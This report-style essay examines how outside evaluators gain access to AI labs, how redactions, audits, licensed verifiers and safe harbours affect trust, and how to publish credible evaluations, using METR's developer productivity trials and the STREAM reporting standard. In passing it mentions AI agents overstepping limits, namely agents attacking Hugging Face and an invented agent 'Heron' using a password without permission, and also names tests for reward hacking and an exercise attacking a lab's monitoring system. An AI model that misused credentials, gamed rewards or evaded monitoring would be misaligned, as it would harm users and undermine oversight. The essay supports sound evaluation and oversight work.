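| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and their reasoning; non-public information from four companies | Leave silently; withhold non-public details | Nothing else important removed, except where noted |
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
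| November assessment | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but redacted nothing from it, probably because METR had seen fewer secrets. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab has interfered. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusion better informed but harder for others to check.

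METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic could address that concern by committing to give METR access for several years, whatever METR published.

### OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on the scope of the work, a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. In a six-week pilot, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). Before starting, Transluce described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*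 what it planned to assess and what it expected to publish, so readers will be able to notice if the final report covers less.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the pilot programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the pilot because the evaluators were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A reader can accept a finding from the pilot and still object if OpenAI describes the evaluators' access as employee-level.

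OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that one of them gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a hole in a safeguard, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense when a model is found to deceive its users, because they may need the warning while the company works on a solution. A fixed deadline would prevent the company from blocking publication by delaying it indefinitely.

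The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter asked for several embedded organisations that could disagree in public. OpenAI has invited four, and Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture. Having several organisations will not meet the Forum's condition if each studies a different part of the company, because they will have no disagreements to publish. Readers would have a better check if two of them answered the same question separately, even if the evaluators covered less ground.

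### What the work costs

Investigating a lab takes more skilled labour than money, at least by METR's published figures. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring system took two people three weeks, and a similar exercise at Anthropic in March took one person three weeks. If each assessment took as much work as November's, METR could examine four labs twice a year with about five full-time staff.

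METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That money will also pay for research, so it doesn't show what an investigation costs, but it suggests that an evaluator can do this work without charging the labs. However, the November assessment focused on one question. Checking a whole company's security, monitoring and safety decisions would take many more people, and few have the expertise. The labs would also have to contribute. METR thanked staff at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report for their substantial effort, and Anthropic supplied free tokens for the November work.

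### Audits and licensed verifiers

Brundage and colleagues want to replace negotiated access with something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally. Standard terms would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between labs and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, much as an American oversight board polices accounting firms.

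Readers would accept redactions more easily if they knew that someone with power over the company or the auditor had seen the missing pages. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would stop a lab from advertising an old audit of a model it has since changed.

The two highest of the plan's four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible because the methods they need do not fully exist. At the level proposed as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors would still rely partly on what the company tells them. The proposal's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might expect work from such a system. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at who would choose the auditors, but it does not make the comparison with accounting wrong.

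Cotra's more serious objection is that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can check whether a company has the cash it reports, but there is no agreed way to check a claim that the risk of losing control of AI is low. She wants the evidence itself to be public. Auditors could start with narrower claims, such as whether a monitoring system covers every agent it is supposed to.

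American lawmakers have taken up the related idea of independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the new laws. California created a system for designating these bodies in September 2026 but does not require AI developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months by federally licensed verifiers.

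Kalkar and colleagues want each verifier to publish both favourable and unfavourable findings, and to state what the review left out and how that limits the conclusion. A verifier who could not see the relevant logs would have to say so. The law could go further and make "insufficient evidence" a formal finding, as prominent as a pass or a failure. A lab that withheld its logs would then get a visibly incomplete result instead of a reassuring report with a caveat at the end. METR did some of this informally when it disclosed the cancelled computing check, but the check had no official result that regulators or customers could act on.

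Labs would learn to treat a verdict of insufficient evidence as routine if every report contained one, so verifiers would need to name the missing evidence and explain which conclusion it prevented. A lab that can choose its verifier may also prefer one who is easily satisfied. Licensing verifiers improves credibility only if the licensing body is willing to revoke licences.

Findings from these verifiers would also be narrow. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only one version of a system in one specific use, and that an update requires a new review. Readers would know exactly what the verifier had checked, but labs change their models so often that many findings would be out of date within months.

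### Government institutes

A government institute does not need a lab's money and has less reason than a small nonprofit to worry about being sued. AISI also held the records of its own hacking exercise, so it could publish its August incident report without first asking Anthropic what the model had done. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as a further report from AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Readers can compare AISI's and Anthropic's accounts of the same runs, which they cannot do when only the lab has the transcripts.

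AISI still needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, as Anthropic's reported refusal to share Mythos 5.1 showed. A law could give AISI a right of access, so that its findings no longer depended on that permission. But governments also promote their national AI industries, and a minister who wanted to attract a lab's investment might prefer a report that drew little attention. Some readers would distrust a state tester for that reason, and others because they oppose regulation.

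Few countries could check AISI's work themselves. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A list of ten participating institutes can therefore make a result look more widely confirmed than it is. Joint tests would be more convincing if at least two institutes ran the models separately and compared their results.

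### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a model without the lab's invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice. Of all these remedies, this comes closest to testing by an anonymous shopper, because the lab would not choose the tester, set a deadline or see a draft. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test on the same product.

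A safe harbour would also need limits, because a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to have been doing research. The harder problem is that a safe harbour protects only people who already have access to the system. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and no outside tester could have opened an account to examine it.

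## How to publish an evaluation that a sceptic can use

Evaluators cannot give themselves the right to test unreleased models, but they can choose how to publish their findings. Eight practices address particular suspicions that sceptics hold. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from medicine, consumer testing and pollution control, because little research exists on how people read AI evaluations.

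| Practice | Suspicion it answers | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in advance what would be alarming and what would be reassuring | Any result would have led to a warning | A badly chosen threshold looks foolish later | Wide use in other sciences, but no test on these readers |
| Publish null results on the same terms | Only frightening results come out | Labs can advertise them | Dutch psychiatrists trusted a drug trial more when the drug did no better |
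| Give rates beside anecdotes | The story is a fluke | Less press coverage | Arithmetic only |
| Publish apart from a product launch | The finding is part of the launch | Users wait longer for a warning | The histories of GPT-2 and Mythos |
| Put conflicts, access limits and redactions on the first page | A company shaped the finding | Some readers discount good work too much | Experiments on doctors, with conflicting results |
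| Invite a critic to help design the test | The evaluator built the test to get this result | Slower work | The history of Stiftung Warentest |
| Allow replication | The numbers are wrong | Preparing data and protecting secrets | A randomised experiment in Gujarat, where repeat measurements were one of several changes |
| Log corrections in public | The evaluator hides its mistakes | Opponents get a list of errors | Parents stopped relying on mistaken car-seat ratings after a retraction |

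METR followed several of these practices in its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, and people misquoted the results anyway.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made skilled programmers faster. Earlier studies had mostly found that it did, but some used artificial tasks and others counted lines of code, which can go up without more work getting done.

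METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, so developers could not save the easy tasks for AI. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's Claude models that were among the best at the time. They reported their own working times, and usually recorded their screens so that METR could check whether they had kept to the rules.

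The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down but weak evidence of how much.

A simple comparison of average times showed a 34% slowdown. But by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and when METR corrected for this, the slowdown fell to 19%. METR put the smaller figure in the headline, although an organisation seeking attention could have used the larger one.

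METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered small payments for accuracy. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time by 39% and the machine-learning experts by 38%. Because those predictions are on record, nobody can easily claim that the result was obvious.

Goedecke wrote in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that he complains a lot about AI studies but admired METR's trial, partly because it used current tools when many researchers were still testing old models.

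### The title of the chart

METR expected people to share the trial's main chart without reading the paper, so its staff debated the title, as METR later described in notes on how it communicates research. One option was to stress that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The evidence for that was stronger, and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. The other was to say that AI had slowed the developers down.

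Many METR researchers believed that AI was already impressive and advancing quickly, and the slowdown was in some tension with METR's own work on time horizons. They would have been more comfortable with the title about overestimation. METR put the slowdown in the title because it was confident that it had measured a real effect. It also used the title and subtitle to tell readers how experienced the developers were, how large their projects were, and how many people and tasks the trial covered.

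METR's general rule is to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. If an evaluator doesn't write the one-sentence version, someone who knows less about the work will. METR learned this from its time-horizon paper, which many people took to be about all tasks, although it covered only software tasks that a computer could score. The paper discussed that limit at length, but METR wished it had made the limit clearer in its blog post.

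An accurate sentence about the trial might read, "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI tools." Each detail prevents a likely mistake. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%*, a Chinese news item from July 2026, left most of them out of its headline. The headline says that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%. A reader who saw only that would not know that the tools were more than a year old.

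### What METR found next

By then METR had published an update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026), which reported that its second experiment had not produced reliable data. The experiment had begun in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The data were therefore likely to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

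METR (2026) published the figures and the data anyway. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR did not conclude that AI makes no difference. It thought developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, and called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Evaluators who test for danger and find none should likewise make clear whether the test was a good one, which would make the result reassuring, or whether it failed to work, in which case readers can learn very little from it.

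METR put its warning before the numbers, but people still misquoted them. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR's notation may have added to the confusion, because it reported "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. Domenic, a participant in the 2025 trial, gave the original interval as -40% to -2%, where the minus signs mean more time. Writing "18% less time" avoids this ambiguity.

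The posts also got the arithmetic wrong. Someone who takes 18% less time gets about 22% more done per hour, and someone who takes 19% longer gets about 16% less done, not 19% less as Sina's headline implied.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). In its summary, METR gave reasons to doubt this result, including that people in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points and that METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

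In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks. Each person used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. METR labelled the pilot a research note that had gone through less review than its other work. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

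Independent evidence also suggests that the 2025 result is out of date. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output. With AI agents, this was partly because code review took longer.

### Deciding in advance what would be alarming

A test for danger also needs a threshold. Readers will trust the threshold more if the evaluator preregistered it, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the plans for their survey experiments.

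McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, included preregistration in a standard for reporting whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its 28 criteria cover six subjects:

- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and a sample question.
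- **Test and scoring:** how many questions there are, what kind they are, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Model:** the exact version, the safeguards that were on, and what the testers did to get its best performance.
- **Results:** typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how well human experts do, or why there is no human comparison.
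- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how soon the model might improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A model's failure on an easy test can be reassuring even if a pass would not be very alarming. In one of the standard's made-up examples, a model takes a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. The testers say beforehand that a score below 60%, which is what science undergraduates get, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering such questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

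In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. No report met seven of the criteria, and no company said concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how they would combine into a verdict.

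The omissions affected what readers could conclude. OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. Google's report compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and may have been level with them on the other three.

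All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own standard. To address this, they sent each company its marks and invited objections before publishing. They also think reporting has become more detailed. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of five leading companies still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

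A company can meet every STREAM criterion with a bad test, because the standard covers only how the test is reported. The reporting is still useful to sceptics, who can use it to see for themselves that the test is bad.

A slanted evaluator can still preregister a threshold so low that almost any model would cross it. It could help to have the threshold agreed beforehand with a critic who expects to disbelieve the result. A critic who has agreed that ten cases of misbehaviour would be worrying will have to explain themselves if they call twenty cases hype.

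Becker and colleagues got outside comments on their trial's design. Their reviewers included Ernest Davis, whose survey they cite on what benchmarks miss. But the acknowledgements also include several METR colleagues and don't show what anyone objected to. A short statement by a critic, published with the results, would be more informative.

### Rates and what they count

One reader of a blog post by Tsai (2025) accused METR of lying about its trial because METR said it had studied 246 tasks, but some charts covered only 74. Those charts showed how developers spent their time. METR had labelled 128 screen recordings by hand and dropped those with problems, such as a large mismatch between the recording and the time the developer reported. The slowdown figure used all 246 tasks, so the accusation was wrong. A caption explaining why the charts covered only 74 tasks would probably have prevented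 it.

Anecdotes need the same treatment. AISI gave the number of runs alongside its story of the agent that invented identities.

When a figure depends on how the evaluator analysed the data, readers need to see what other analyses would give. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up on Anthropic's index could have been anything from 1.1 to 2.9 had METR analysed the data differently.

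Evaluators should also say how they arrived at a range. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up was a judgement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called it a "CI", or confidence interval, which suggests it was calculated.

### The first page and the launch date

METR's November assessment of Anthropic opens with a paragraph on redactions, before the summary of findings. The companion review, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, opens in much the same way. Using one format for both prevents an evaluator from mentioning a company's influence only when the findings are unwelcome.

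Chen and Stratton did something similar on the first page of their study of firms. They named their funders and said that the company supplying their data had checked the manuscript only for confidential information, not for its scientific content. AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, so moving the disclosure to the first page would take little extra work.

Timing is harder to control, because the lab decides when to launch a model. But an evaluator can announce its publication date before it has any results, and keep to that date whatever it finds. Publishing a few weeks after the launch also leaves more time for checking. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety staff have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release. But people may use a dangerous product in the meantime, so the evaluator should tell the lab about an urgent problem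 at once, and warn the public if the lab does not act.

### Replication and corrections

METR (2025) released the trial's data and code, so anyone who doubts the 19% figure can recalculate it. Nguyen and Fithian did a similar recalculation for METR's time horizons. Repeating the whole trial is harder and may now be impossible, because METR found in its second attempt that by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

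Papers also change after publication. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown in the first version of the trial paper and 21 in a later version. Both versions are public, but a reader has to compare them to find the difference. A correction log would list the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change and whether it affects the conclusion. It could also link to later results, such as METR's February update.

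A correction log does not reach people who saw only the headline. Evaluators can send a correction to everyone who received the original announcement and display it as prominently on their own site, but they can't make a news outlet update an old story.

### An invented finding, rewritten

Suppose an evaluator has tested an AI agent called Heron. Both are invented, as are all the numbers here. The evaluator's first draft of a headline finding reads: "Heron steals passwords and breaks into accounts to get its way."

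A more useful version would be:

> Heron used a password without permission in 18 of 600 test runs (3%; 95% confidence interval 2% to 5%). All 18 cases came from the 300 runs in which it could not finish its task by permitted means. The previous model did this in 3 of 600 runs on the same tasks. The tests took place in a simulated company with the developer's monitoring switched off, so they do not show how often this would happen in real use. Before testing, the evaluator and an outside critic agreed that ten or more cases would be alarming. The developer gave free access and removed nothing from this summary.

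The new version is longer but no milder, since it reports that Heron passed a threshold for alarm and misbehaved six times as often as its predecessor. It also gives the rate as 6% on the impossible tasks and zero on the others, which helps the developer see where to look. It drops "to get its way" because counting runs cannot establish a motive. A newspaper that printed only the first sentence would still give its readers an accurate rate.

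The same format would work for a reassuring result. If Heron had misused no passwords in 600 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The summary should say so, because at that rate a company that ran Heron a million times would see about 5,000 cases.

### Urgent warnings and dangerous details

A reader who meets six qualifications before the finding may give up or conclude that nothing happened. The finding should come first, followed only by the limits that would change what a reader does about it. The other limits should go in the full report. METR set a good precedent when it chose a chart title that did not hide a surprising result behind a safer one.

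Cautious wording can also mislead by understating, which was Brinsa's complaint about Anthropic's public account of its research speed-up.

Some warnings are too urgent to delay for a critic, a preregistered plan and a full review. If agents are attacking real computers, the evaluator should publish what it knows, mark it as provisional and give a date for the full report. METR does part of this when it labels work as a research note, so readers know it has been checked less.

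Other details are unsafe to publish, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards or the steps for modifying a virus. Under STREAM, a company can leave these out if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. An evaluator can also black out the pathogen's name in a sample question and still show how hard the test is. Vouching won't convince a reader who also distrusts the institute, so it helps if the body that vouches has different ties from the evaluator.

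Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out how they got the best performance from a model because the information would help attackers or is commercially valuable. Developers should say which reason applies, since protecting the public is a better reason for secrecy than protecting a trade secret. Neither reason applies to much of what was missing from the reports they scored, such as human baselines and confidence intervals, which would seldom help anyone build a weapon.
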